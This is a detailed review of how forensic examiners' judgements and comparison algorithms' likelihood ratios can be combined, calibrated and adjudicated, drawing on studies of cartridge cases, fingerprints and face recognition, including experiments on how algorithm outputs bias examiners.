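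Double counting is most extreme when an examiner sees the algorithm's output first and always adopts it. Multiplying the two LRs of 19 for "same source" would give 361, but the correct figure is still 19 because the examiner's opinion adds no new information. Real examiners do not copy the output so completely, but simple multiplication is also unreliable when the output partly influences them, or when the algorithm compares features the examiner has marked. A laboratory that wants to multiply the LRs needs the examiner to form an opinion before seeing the output, and preferably an algorithm that works from the image itself.

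### Putting judgements on a common scale

Multiplication also requires each LR to come from a well-calibrated system. *A response to Busey & Klutzke (2022)* (Morrison, 2022) describes a system as well calibrated if each LR value it outputs occurs that many times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. An LR of 100, for example, should occur 100 times as often among same-source test pairs. To calibrate a system, a laboratory collects its responses to pairs of known origin, fits a statistical model to them, and uses the model to convert later responses. Morrison wants laboratories to do this for examiners' judgements as well as for programs' outputs.

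Without this step, an examiner's "identification" can be given too much weight. In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) divide examiners' rate of correct identifications for bullets, 0.77, by their rate of false ones, 0.0079, to get an LR of about 97. They think the term may imply an LR of 10,000 or more. Suppose an algorithm contradicts the identification with an LR of 1/19, and the examiner's and algorithm's errors are independent. Using 10,000 for the identification gives a combined LR of about 530, which appears to strongly favour the examiner's conclusion, while using 97 gives about 5.

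An "inconclusive" answer needs the same treatment, because it is not always neutral. Lund and Iyer cite a study of cartridge cases by Baldwin and colleagues (2014) in which examiners gave this answer for 11 of 1,090 same-gun comparisons and 735 of 2,180 different-gun comparisons. It was therefore about 33 times as common when the guns differed. If we again assume independence, combining this answer with an algorithm's LR of 19 in favour of one gun would give an LR of about 0.6, which slightly favours different guns. The ratio would not apply to every laboratory, because some restrict when an examiner may eliminate a gun, which leads examiners to call more different-gun pairs inconclusive.

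The amount of test data also matters. Lund and Iyer imagine a juror, Alice, who knows nothing about a fingerprint examiner's record but assumes he has some skill. She gives his identification an LR of only 4. She then learns of a study in which examiners made 3,663 identifications in 5,969 same-source comparisons and 6 in 4,083 different-source comparisons, and her LR rises to 358. This is below 418, the ratio of the two rates, because she allows for the chance that six errors understate the true error rate. This caution matters more for conflicts, because a particular combination of answers occurs less often in tests than either answer alone.

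Examiners and algorithms may also calculate different things. Riva and colleagues found that once firearms examiners had explained the differences between two marks, they in effect set the numerator of the LR to about 1. The system always estimates how often one gun would produce marks that differ this much. If such a result occurs in 1 of 20 comparisons of marks from the same gun and 1 of 1,000 from different guns, the LR is 50, but an examiner who sets the numerator to 1 gets 1,000. Her LR would be 20 times the algorithm's even if both used the same estimate of how rare the features are.

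### Letting test cases set the weights

A laboratory does not have to guess how far the two sources of evidence overlap. It can have examiners and the algorithm assess the same known pairs and then fit a model to the results. Logistic regression, the method Morrison recommends for related problems, would use a formula such as this:

log LR (combined) = a + b × log LR (examiner) + c × log LR (algorithm)

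Fitting adjusts a, b and c until the model's predictions match the known answers as closely as possible. If the test set contains unequal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, the laboratory must also subtract the effect of that imbalance. Simple multiplication is the special case in which a is 0 and the weights b and c are both 1. The fit reduces b if an examiner tends to overstate her evidence, and reduces one or both weights if the algorithm mostly repeats information already in her opinion.

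Suppose the fit gives a = 0, b = 0.7 and c = 0.6. In the earlier example, agreement on "same source" would have an LR of about 84, not 855. When only the examiner favours "same source", the LR would be about 2.5, almost the same as before. With these weights, a laboratory that multiplied the LRs would make its worst error when the examiner and the algorithm agree, and those cases are not sent to adjudication.

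The cartridge-case system shows that a joint calculation can give a very different result from multiplying separate LRs. In test A, the LR for the firing-pin marks was close to 1 and the LR for the breech-face marks was much larger. Multiplying the averages would give about 50,000, but the system's joint figure was about 630. A joint calculation is not always better, however. In test B, the joint figure favoured the wrong proposition, although the breech-face marks alone did not. The system reduces six scores to two by keeping the combinations that vary most, which may not be the ones that best separate same-source from different-source pairs. Only a method that uses the known answers to set the weights is designed to find the combinations that best separate the pairs.

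### When an override improves accuracy

An examiner's overrides improve accuracy only if she is right more often than the algorithm in the cases she overrides. Her accuracy across all cases is not enough to establish this. If she overrides the algorithm in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, while the algorithm was right in the other 40, the laboratory gains 20 correct results. If the numbers are reversed, it loses 20.

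In the table above, with equal numbers of each type of pair, the algorithm is right 95 per cent of the time and the examiner 94 per cent. Yet when the examiner favours one source and the algorithm does not, she is right in 450 of 640 cases, or 70 per cent, so overriding the algorithm would raise accuracy. When the algorithm favours one source and she does not, she is right in only 490 of 1,440 cases, or 34 per cent, and overriding the algorithm would lower accuracy.

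This advice changes with the mix of cases. Suppose there are ten different-source pairs for every same-source pair, as there might be when examiners check many candidates from a database search. The examiner is now right in 19 per cent of the conflicts where only she favours one source, and in 84 per cent of those where only the algorithm does. The overrides that used to help now do harm, even though neither the examiner nor the algorithm has become more or less skilled. Before a laboratory adopts an override policy from a validation study, it needs to check whether its own cases have a similar mix.

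Accuracy also gives equal weight to a false identification and a missed one. With equal numbers of each type of comparison, overriding the algorithm whenever only the examiner favours a common source adds 450 correct identifications and 190 false ones. A laboratory could reasonably reject that rule even though it reduces the total number of errors.

Classifying answers as right or wrong is too coarse for disputes about the strength of evidence. A common alternative is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises each test result according to how misleading it is. For a different-source pair, the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + LR. A neutral LR of 1 gets a penalty of 1, while the LR of about 2,500 that the cartridge-case system gave in test B gets a penalty of about 11. An examiner who replaced that LR with a neutral one would reduce the penalty considerably without identifying the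 right source.

The best reason for an override is a relevant fact that the algorithm does not use. Suppose an algorithm gives a high score to 95 per cent of same-source pairs and 5 per cent of different-source pairs, so a high score has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 19. The examiner notices that both primers carry the same scratches from manufacture, and 60 per cent of different-source pairs with such scratches score highly. For this pair the LR is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6. She only needs to recognise that the usual reference data do not describe this pair, even if she is no better than the algorithm at comparing marks.

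However, the fact must bear on the comparison itself. If the examiner lets a suspect's confession strengthen her opinion, the court counts the confession twice, because it also hears about it separately. She should also look for unusual features, such as scratches, whether or not the algorithm agrees with her. If she looks only when it disagrees, she will find reasons to reject those results and miss the same faults in results that support her opinion.

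Riva and colleagues address this by setting some grounds for dismissal in advance. They discard an LR when its numerator and denominator are both below 0.0001, because neither proposition then explains the marks well. In one example, the numerator was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the denominator about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The resulting LR would look like overwhelming evidence for different guns, but the comparison lay far outside anything in the reference data. The rule applies whichever proposition the LR supports, so an examiner cannot use it selectively. It did not catch every problem. In test B, it flagged the firing-pin marks but not the joint LR.

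### Which figure to report

Morrison comes closest to saying that a laboratory should report only the validated system's output. He prefers LRs calculated from relevant data, measurements and statistical models, because such methods are transparent, reproducible, resistant to cognitive bias and easier to validate. He opposes LRs based solely on a practitioner's training and experience. But he says a laboratory should use a more subjective system if it tests better in a particular situation. By this principle, an examiner who wants to override the algorithm would need test results showing that her overrides improve performance.

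One reply is that the system that is best on average may be unusable or misleading in a particular case, as the cartridge-case tests showed. Another is that an LR calculated from a similarity score can leave out information that an examiner can see in the marks, even when it is perfectly calibrated for the score. *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, a 2019 critique of such LRs, points out that complex evidence such as fingerprints requires a model of many features at once. A similarity score compresses those features into a single number. Reporting the system alone is easiest to defend when tests cover the type of evidence in question and show that examiners add nothing.

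Aggadi and colleagues suggest that when people use software to support their conclusions, they should give a single LR for the person and the software together. Their own method is an example of how this might work. They assumed that each answer given by 173 firearms examiners in a test reflected a position on a hidden scale of support for the items having the same source. For each pair of items, they fitted a bell curve to the examiners' positions. They then added up the curves for the same-source pairs and, separately, for the different-source pairs. The LR at any point on the scale was the ratio of the two totals.

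LRs could differ greatly even among pairs that most examiners had identified. One pair of bullets, identified in 30 of 52 answers, had an LR of about 5, while another, identified in 36 of 38, had an LR of about 5,100. To apply the method in casework, an examiner would place her comparison on a line beside about six benchmark pairs with known LRs. Although individual examiners made errors, pooling their answers gave every same-source pair a higher LR than every different-source pair.

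Morrison (2025), in *Commentary on: Aggadi N, Zeller K, Busey T*, welcomes the use of likelihood ratios but argues that those of Aggadi and colleagues are not meaningful in a particular case. The data come from many examiners, and the examiner in the case may be much better or worse than their average. The test items may also have been easier or harder than the evidence in the case. Finally, the examiners knew they were being tested, and Morrison cites research in which firearms examiners gave more inconclusive answers when they recognised a test. He adds that Aggadi and colleagues have not demonstrated the benchmark step.

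His remedy is to start with data from many examiners and gradually update the figures for each examiner with her own results from blind tests that the laboratory slips into her normal work. A logistic regression could include terms for the examiner, the difficulty of the conditions, and how well that examiner copes with those conditions. The same design would suit an examiner working with an algorithm if the laboratory recorded both the examiner's and the algorithm's results for every test.

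Morrison's objections are sound, but his remedy needs data that would take years to collect. At the false-positive rate found for bullets, an examiner would make about eight false identifications in 1,000 different-source tests. Splitting those eight by the algorithm's output and the condition of the evidence would leave almost none in each category. Until more data accumulated, a combined figure for a rare type of conflict would depend mostly on other examiners' results, and a report should state this. The benchmark pairs would at least help to separate easy comparisons from hard ones, but they would not help to show how good an examiner is.

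The remaining option is to report both results separately. Riva and colleagues propose something similar for use within the laboratory, but not as a format for court reports. They foresee a trial period in which the system runs alongside examiners, under their direction and with full documentation. If it performs well, it might become a "systematic second expert", and the laboratory would then handle conflicts with it as it handles those between two people. Lund and Iyer's argument supports giving both results to the court as well. They argue that people who receive an expert's opinion must decide for themselves how much weight it deserves, and that adopting the expert's LR as one's own departs from Bayesian reasoning. On their view, a laboratory that reports only its preferred figure withholds information the court could use.

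A juror who hears two results will not know how much they overlap. She might treat agreement as two independent confirmations, or assume that conflicting results cancel out. Lund and Iyer note that many laypeople mistake an LR for the odds that a proposition is true, and Aggadi and colleagues report a tendency to add pieces of evidence when they should be multiplied. Separate results therefore need to be accompanied by joint test data. A report could state how often the examiner and the algorithm disagree in this way on same-source test pairs, and how often on different-source ones. In the invented example, those rates are 450 and 190 in 10,000, and a court can learn more about the conflict from them than from either an LR of 45 or an LR of 1/19.

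## Accuracy studies of examiners and algorithms on the same evidence

To learn whether the examiner or the algorithm tends to be right when they disagree, researchers have to test both on the same items and know the correct answers. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Firearm examination*, did this for cartridge cases with examiners from 32 forensic institutes around the world. Research on faces has also measured the effect of averaging the two judgements.

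### Cartridge cases: 73 answer forms and a 3D score

Mattijssen and colleagues made 54 comparison sets, each with one questioned cartridge case and two reference cases from a single firearm. In the different-source sets, the two firearms shared a calibre, a manufacturer and class characteristics, so the examiners had to rely on finer detail. The researchers dropped six sets before the analysis, leaving 36 same-source and 12 different-source sets. Three of the dropped sets combined different breech faces with the same firing pin, so they had no single right answer. For the other three, there were no comparable cartridge cases to set the algorithm's threshold.

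The examiners worked from resin replicas, so they all saw the same marks. They returned 73 answer forms, 69 from individuals and four from institutes that could share the work among their staff. For each type of mark, examiners chose the proposition it supported, then graded the strength of that support on a six-point scale and stated whether they would report the decision in casework or call the comparison inconclusive. They could decline to choose if a mark had no suitable features.

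The algorithm used three-dimensional scans of the original cartridge cases. It filtered out the overall shape of each surface, then shifted and rotated one surface against the other to find the closest match. The score is the correlation at that position, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers had too few cartridge cases of each make to calculate reliable LRs, so they used a threshold score in place of an LR of 1. This was halfway between the score for the two reference cases and the average score for different firearms of the same make and calibre. Unlike the examiners, the algorithm had to decide every comparison.

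| Marks | Decisions by | Correct on same-source sets | Correct on different-source sets | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breech face | Examiners | 95.4% | 86.2% | 7.0% |
| Breech face | Algorithm | 94.4% (34 of 36) | 91.7% (11 of 12) | 6.3% |
| Firing pin | Examiners | 95.3% | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| Firing pin | Algorithm | 94.4% (34 of 36) | 100% (12 of 12) | 4.2% |
| Both combined | Examiners | 97.2% | 88.2% | 5.1% |
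| Both combined | Algorithm | 97.1% (33 of 34) | 100% (11 of 11) | 2.2% |

The examiners did slightly better on same-source sets and the algorithm on different-source sets. The algorithm's advantage on different-source sets rests on very little evidence, because one more error on the breech-face marks would have lowered its rate to 83.3 per cent, below the examiners'.

The algorithm's combined figures exclude three sets in which the two types of mark gave opposite results, which the researchers counted as inconclusive. This is like requiring two methods to agree, and it removed most of the errors. One error remained because both marks from the same firearm scored too low. Each type of mark missed two of the 36 same-source sets, and if the misses were unrelated, the chance of any overlap would be about 11 per cent. One shared error is too few to show whether the two types of mark tend to miss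 the same sets.

### What those rates imply for a conflict

If the errors of the examiner and the algorithm are independent given the truth, the LRs for their answers can be multiplied. Mattijssen and colleagues summarise the examiners' rates as at least 95.3 per cent for same-source comparisons and at least 86.2 per cent for different-source ones. The algorithm's corresponding rates are 94.4 per cent and at least 91.7 per cent. "At least" here refers to the lower of the rates for the two types of mark. With these figures, the two possible conflicts give:

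Examiner "same", algorithm "different": (0.953/0.138) × (0.056/0.917) ≈ 0.42

Examiner "different", algorithm "same": (0.047/0.862) × (0.944/0.083) ≈ 0.62

Both results are close to 1, so a conflict leaves little evidence either way. The LR is about 79 when the examiner and the algorithm both answer "same" and about 1/300 when both answer "different". Using only the breech-face rates avoids mixing the two types of mark and gives nearly the same values for the conflicts, 0.42 and 0.61.

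If same-source and different-source cases were equally common, the items would share a source in about 30 per cent of conflicts of the first type and 38 per cent of the second, so whichever of the examiner and the algorithm answered "different" would be right more often. Mattijssen and colleagues included more same-source sets because these are more common in casework. At their ratio of three to one, the percentages rise to about 56 and 65, and whichever answered "same" would be right more often. These rates therefore give no reason to always trust the examiner or always trust the algorithm when they conflict.

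The LRs are also uncertain because the algorithm's false-positive rate is estimated from one error in 12 comparisons. If the true rate were 2 per cent instead of 8.3, the LR for the second conflict would be about 2.6. At 20 per cent, it would be about 0.26. The problem is worst for the firing-pin marks. The algorithm made no false positives on them, so the formula gives its "same" an infinite LR, which no examiner's judgement could outweigh. Yet an algorithm with a true false-positive rate of 20 per cent would still make no false positives in 12 such comparisons about 7 per cent of the time.

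The LR also depends on the examiner, since individual error rates ranged from 0 to 24 per cent. If an examiner had the average rate on same-source sets but a false-positive rate of only 2 per cent, the LR for the first conflict would rise from 0.42 to about 2.9. A laboratory that used the group's average for her would conclude that the evidence favoured different sources when it actually favoured the same source.

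The assumption of independence has some support. Mattijssen and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the strength of support that examiners reported, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For same-source sets, the correlation averaged 0.38 for breech-face marks and 0.32 for firing-pin marks. For different-source sets, it averaged 0.11 and −0.07. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that the score averages similarity over a whole surface, while examiners can concentrate on particular features.

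Low correlations suggest that the algorithm adds information of its own, but they do not rule out shared errors on a few deceptive pairs. They may also understate how closely the examiners and the algorithm agree, because they pooled all makes and calibres, and the researchers found that score distributions differed between them. The algorithm made so few errors that even a direct count of shared errors would be too small to show whether it and the examiners tend to err on the same pairs.

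### Decisions that examiners would not report

Although the examiners all had identical replicas, some would have reported a decision on every comparison, while at least one examiner would have done so on only 6 per cent. About 80 per cent of the inconclusive judgements followed a correct decision. Mattijssen and colleagues conclude that examiners were reluctant to decide difficult cases and that courts lose useful evidence as a result.

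They also suggest that examiners were more certain of their wrong decisions than of their right ones, but the results for breech-face marks suggest the opposite. The examiners judged a mark inconclusive after 49 of their 101 wrong "same" decisions and 374 of their 2,009 correct ones, so their caution screened out errors but also withheld many correct answers. Inconclusive judgements followed correct "same" decisions 7.6 times as often as wrong ones because correct ones were about 20 times as common. Of all the breech-face decisions the examiners withheld, 14 per cent were wrong, compared with about 5 per cent of those they would have reported.

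An algorithm may be most useful when the examiner's judgement is inconclusive, because the combined result then gives a court more information than a conflict between two firm answers. On breech-face marks, examiners withheld their decision in about 20 per cent of same-source comparisons and 36 per cent of different-source ones, so an inconclusive judgement has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 0.55. Assuming the examiner's and algorithm's results are independent, the combined LR is about 6 if the algorithm favours one firearm as the source of both marks, and about 1/30 if it favours two different firearms.

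The examiners' stated strengths of support were less reliable. Examiners used numerical ranges on 21 of the answer forms, so the researchers could check calibration. "Moderate support" for a single firearm meant an LR between 10 and 100. There were three same-source sets for every different-source set, so such decisions should have been wrong between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the time. For most grades, error rates were much higher than the stated strengths implied, a sign of overconfidence.

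When examiners favoured the view that one firearm was used, they erred less often as their stated support increased, so a laboratory could in principle use test data to correct the scale. When they favoured two firearms, stated support was not significantly related to accuracy. An adjudicator should therefore be wary of resolving a conflict in an examiner's favour because she is very sure that the firearms differ.

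### Where an algorithm's scores overlap

Cuellar, Gonzalez and Dror (2022), in *Human and machine similarity judgments in forensic firearm comparisons*, studied comparisons that were hard for an algorithm. They used 108 two-dimensional images of cartridge cases from 12 pistols. The algorithm scored each pair by the highest correlation it could obtain between the breech-face marks. Same-source pairs averaged 0.40 and different-source pairs 0.14, but the lowest same-source scores overlapped with the highest different-source scores.

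The researchers then asked 120 people, recruited online and untrained in firearm examination, to rate the similarity of pairs from this difficult region on a scale from 0 to 100. Same-source pairs received an average rating of 49.0 and different-source pairs 27.6. A second group of 120 people saw the same pairs mixed with easier ones and gave them similar ratings, averaging 50.3 and 29.6. People could therefore pick up some information that was not reflected in the algorithm's score.

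This does not show that untrained people are better than the algorithm. Cuellar and colleagues picked the difficult pairs because the algorithm could not separate them, which put it at a disadvantage. The participants also saw the whole image, including the firing-pin mark, whereas the algorithm used only the breech face. Individual ratings had standard deviations of about 27 points, more than the gap between the two averages.

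Based on their results alone, Cuellar and colleagues suggest that people should first separate matches from non-matches, and the algorithm should then grade similarity within each group. The second step has little support, because they defined high and low similarity by the algorithm's own scores. People who ranked pairs differently from the algorithm would count as worse at grading, even if their ranking was correct. The researchers warn against generalising and call for tests with trained examiners.

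The study is more useful for showing where an examiner's opinion might add something. If the algorithm's score is about equally common among same-source and different-source comparisons, its likelihood ratio is near 1, so it hardly contradicts an examiner who sees clear detail. A disagreement is harder to explain when the score is far from that range.

### How often fingerprint examiners disagree with one another

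A conflict with an algorithm may look less alarming when compared with ordinary disagreement between examiners. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) reports earlier research in which a second examiner reached the same conclusion for 87 per cent of correct identifications and 80 per cent of correct exclusions. An algorithm that failed to support 13 per cent of a laboratory's correct identifications would disagree with the examiners about as often as a second examiner did in that research.

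Hicklin and colleagues, from the research company Noblis and the FBI Laboratory, analysed four sets of test data to find out why examiners differ. In the largest, 169 examiners made 17,121 comparisons, with an average of 23 examiners for each pair of prints. The quality of the mark explained much of the disagreement, as examiners tended to be unanimous about the best and worst marks and to disagree about mediocre ones. A laboratory could therefore use a program that scores image quality to predict where examiners are likely to disagree.

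Examiners also have personal thresholds for how much detail they need. Leaving aside marks on which everyone agreed, predictions of whether an examiner would judge a mark good enough for identification were wrong 19 per cent of the time when based on her colleagues' majority view, and 14 per cent when a model also allowed for her own tendencies. An algorithm's threshold stays where the laboratory sets it, so a bold examiner would tend to make identifications that the algorithm does not support, and a cautious one would tend to withhold identifications that it does support. Sorting a log of conflicts by examiner would reveal this pattern, which an adjudicator handling one case at a time could easily miss.

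Most of the remaining variation came from examiners changing their minds when they saw a mark again. Hicklin and colleagues calculate that an examiner with a 90 per cent chance of accepting a mark would give a different answer on a second viewing 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.90² − 0.10²). For a mark exactly on the examiner's threshold, the figure would be 50 per cent. Some conflicts with an algorithm would therefore disappear if the same examiner repeated the comparison a few months later, even with no new information.

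The reporting scale also affects the number of conflicts counted. In a test with deliberately difficult prints, pairs of examiners agreed on 59 per cent of conclusions on a three-option scale and 40 per cent on a seven-option scale, but directly opposite conclusions fell from 7 to 3 per cent. Laboratories that count conflicts between examiners and an algorithm need to state the scale, or their figures will not be comparable.

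Two examiners can agree and both be wrong. Across three of the studies, more than one examiner made a false identification on each of four pairs of prints from different people. In the main test, other examiners repeated 15 per cent of the false exclusions. These results compare examiners with each other, so they do not show whether an algorithm would have made the same errors. A laboratory could run its program on the four pairs to find out.

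### Averaging examiners and face recognition software

Research on face recognition offers a way to combine an examiner's judgement with an algorithm's without first choosing between them. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested people and algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. The 184 participants, including 57 forensic facial examiners, rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from high confidence that the photographs showed different people to high confidence that they showed the same person.

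The usual measure of accuracy in this work is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best algorithm scored 0.958, which means it correctly ranked 92 of the 96 possible match-ups between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes the combination of one facial examiner and an algorithm as perfectly accurate, but the test was so small that this meant correcting only four match-ups.

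The same data give a less favourable result when all participants are included. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings of each of the 184 participants with the algorithm's. The mean AUC was 0.944, slightly lower than the algorithm's alone, because some weak participants reduced the average.

The researchers found a clearer pattern when they compared how accurate each partner was alone, in both this test and an earlier one. The earlier test had 84 pairs of faces and 73 participants, 27 of them forensic examiners. To combine a person with the algorithm, the researchers rescaled the algorithm's scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair of faces. The closer the two partners were in accuracy, the more the average improved on the better partner's accuracy.

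On the 84-pair test, the algorithm's AUC was 0.947. Adding a person's judgements could improve on the algorithm alone if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 lower, which means at least 0.855. On the 20-pair test, the largest gap at which this held was 0.188. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the two when they are close in accuracy and otherwise using the more accurate one, which in their data was the algorithm.

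| 84-pair face test | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Every person averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Averaged only if within 0.092, otherwise algorithm alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Averaging each person's judgements with the algorithm's gave a worse result than the algorithm alone in about a quarter of cases. The selective rule prevented this, partly because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data they used to assess it. Testing the rule on new participants and new photographs would be stricter. The algorithms are also old, and a more accurate one might leave fewer examiners close enough to it in accuracy to help.

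When an examiner and an algorithm disagree, the average falls on the side of whichever judgement is further from the middle of the scale. Suppose 1 means certainly the same person, 5 means certainly different people, and 3 is the dividing line. If an examiner answers 2 and the algorithm's rescaled score is 4.6, the average is 3.3, which favours different people. If she had answered 1, the average would be 2.8, which favours the same person. This is sensible if more confident judgements are more accurate, but the results for firearms examiners who favoured a conclusion of different guns showed that they may not be.

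The rule also gives an examiner's opinion either half the total weight or none. The regression described earlier could instead give a weaker examiner a small weight. Both methods require test results for each examiner, and the test has to resemble the work. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic examiners scored 90 per cent on a test of face pairs but 69 per cent on one modelled on reviewing candidate lists from face recognition software. An examiner who could improve the algorithm's results on the first task might make them worse on the second.

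### Test conditions and real conflicts

Researchers build test sets to answer particular questions, so the rate of conflict in a test may not match the rate in casework. Hicklin and colleagues filled one test with prints that had caused errors or seemed likely to. The cartridge-case examiners worked from replicas, which show detail less clearly than the originals. They also judged each mark separately, had no colleague to check their decisions and knew they were in a study.

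The error rates also depend on how forced decisions are counted. From the same answers, the examiners' false-positive rate on breech-face marks is 13.8 per cent if all decisions count, 11.2 per cent if the decisions they would have called inconclusive are left out, and 7.1 per cent if those decisions stay in the total but do not count as errors. With the last method, the LRs for the two conflicts on breech-face marks are about 0.66 and 0.46 instead of 0.42 and 0.61, so the evidence is still weak in both, but the first LR is now the larger.

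Examiners can usually decline to decide. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 firearms examiners in the United States, found that their firm conclusions were rarely wrong but that a substantial share of comparisons ended as inconclusive. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 7 per cent of the examiners worked under policies that restrict eliminations. Even if the marks were clear and an algorithm correctly favoured different guns, these examiners might report only "inconclusive".

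In all these studies, people made their judgements without seeing the algorithm's output. The results cannot be applied to an examiner who sees the output first, because *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people aided by a simulated face recognition system did worse on average than the system alone.

Few studies report accuracy separately for cases where the examiner and the algorithm disagree, and a study that did so would have to be very large to include enough of the rare errors. At the false-identification rate that Aggadi and colleagues used for bullets, researchers would need more than 6,000 different-source comparisons to collect 50 false identifications by examiners, and only those that the algorithm got right would be conflicts.

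## Experiments on forensic comparison tasks

When an examiner agrees with an algorithm, the case file cannot show whether the output influenced her or whether she would have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers can test whether outputs influence judgements by changing the output while keeping the evidence the same. If people judge the prints or faces differently, the output must have caused the difference.

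### Moving a print up and down the AFIS list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 working fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. They then inserted the matching print at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out. Different examiners received different versions of the list for the same mark. The examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in total. The first experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2012.

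They spent longest on the matching print when it was at the top. However, they missed it about as often in every position: 26.2 per cent of the time at the top, 28.3 per cent near the top, 31.3 per cent near the bottom and 26.3 per cent at the bottom. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Position was related to misses only when Dror and Wertheim took viewing time into account. Examiners who made quick comparisons missed more matches, especially below the top position. If the researchers' model used seconds and natural logarithms, it implies that an examiner who looked at a matching print for 20 seconds would miss it 42 per cent of the time in the top position and 55 per cent lower down. At two and a half minutes, the figures would be about 28 and 27 per cent. But examiners chose how long to look, and they may have moved on quickly because a print looked unpromising. Dror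 and Wertheim accept that they cannot tell whether haste caused the errors.

False identifications were much rarer. There were 49, or 0.09 per cent of all comparisons, and most involved the first or second candidate. Thirty-seven came from lists in which the examiner had identified more than one print, so she may have clicked the wrong button. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top of their lists.

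Dror and Wertheim attribute this pattern to the ranking, partly because some examiners identified a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down. This argument is weaker than it looks because the software had ranked the other candidates by similarity, which put the wrong prints most like the mark at the top. An examiner could overlook the true match, as happened in more than a quarter of cases, and then choose a similar print without being influenced by its rank.

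Their second experiment provides better evidence. In some lists, the researchers scrambled the candidates, so that the rank and displayed score were unrelated to the print beside them. In the ten-candidate lists, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times as high when the candidates were scrambled. Across scrambled and unscrambled lists, the odds of a false identification fell by about 70 per cent with each step down the list. Similarity cannot easily explain this, because a lookalike is no more likely to be at the top of a scrambled list than anywhere else. But these figures rest on only 16 false identifications. The top candidate also had the highest score, so the examiners could have been following either the score or the rank.

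The third experiment used new prints and varied both the order and the scores. The position of the matching print had no significant effect on viewing time or misses, so the clearest result of the first experiment did not recur. Examiners spent longer on matching prints with higher scores. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' overall conclusion that rank influences examiners more than scores do, although examiners may have spent longer on these prints because they had more detail to compare.

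These experiments are unusual because the examiners did not know they were being studied. They give reasonable grounds to think that an AFIS list can affect how examiners divide their attention, and some evidence that it makes them more likely to falsely identify candidates at the top. They do not show that examiners generally miss more matches further down the list. The database was also small, and a search of tens of millions of prints would return closer lookalikes, which might make false identifications more common.

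### Random scores beside faces

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how confidence scores affect people's comparisons of faces. They recruited 156 adults online, none of them professional facial examiners, and told them that the study compared two facial recognition programs. They excluded seven who guessed its real purpose, leaving 149. In one task, participants saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and three candidate faces with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. The scores were unrelated to the faces, which appeared in random order. All three candidates were lookalikes and presumably innocent, so the right answer was "none of them".

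| Displayed score | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score. Yet the 110 who identified someone chose each of the three faces about equally often.

The change in ratings still matters, even though it did not affect the choices. A laboratory that reports only identifications would have seen no effect, but one that reports degrees of support might have reported stronger support for the face with the highest score. Methods that combine the examiner's judgement with the algorithm's also depend on graded ratings. If the score has already raised the examiner's rating, combining the two counts the score twice. A small shift can also change a decision, but only when the evidence is close to the examiner's threshold.

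The even spread of identifications is also weaker evidence than it appears. With only 110 identifications, the true share for the face with the top score could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 43 per cent, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Many participants seem to have paid little attention. When asked afterwards to pick out the true statements from a list of six about the candidates, only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors.

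The first face always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84, so some of the difference in ratings could be due to the order in which participants saw the faces. The result is still relevant to real candidate lists, which usually put the highest score first, but it cannot show what would happen if a laboratory hid the scores and kept the order.

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details, and these did affect whom people chose. Among the 84 participants who identified someone, 51.2 per cent chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, 26.2 per cent chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 22.6 per cent chose the man who had supposedly served in the military. This might mean that biographical details influence people more than scores do. However, this task used faces of Black men and the other used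 faces of white men, and most of the participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and bias tends to have more effect on difficult comparisons.

### Labels that were right half the time

Some systems label two faces "same person" or "different people" instead of giving a ranked list. In an experiment, Fysh and Bindemann found that people matched faces less accurately when the label was wrong. They suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this explanation with 376 paid volunteers and excluded 33 who gave wrong answers about celebrities' faces.

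The volunteers compared 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and rated their certainty on a seven-point scale. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label beside each pair, and one was told that the labels came from a computer, the other that they came from a person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers in these two groups and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information. The table counts "not sure" as an answer of "different people".

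| True answer | Correct with no label | Correct with a right label | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Different people | 81% | 83% | 75% |

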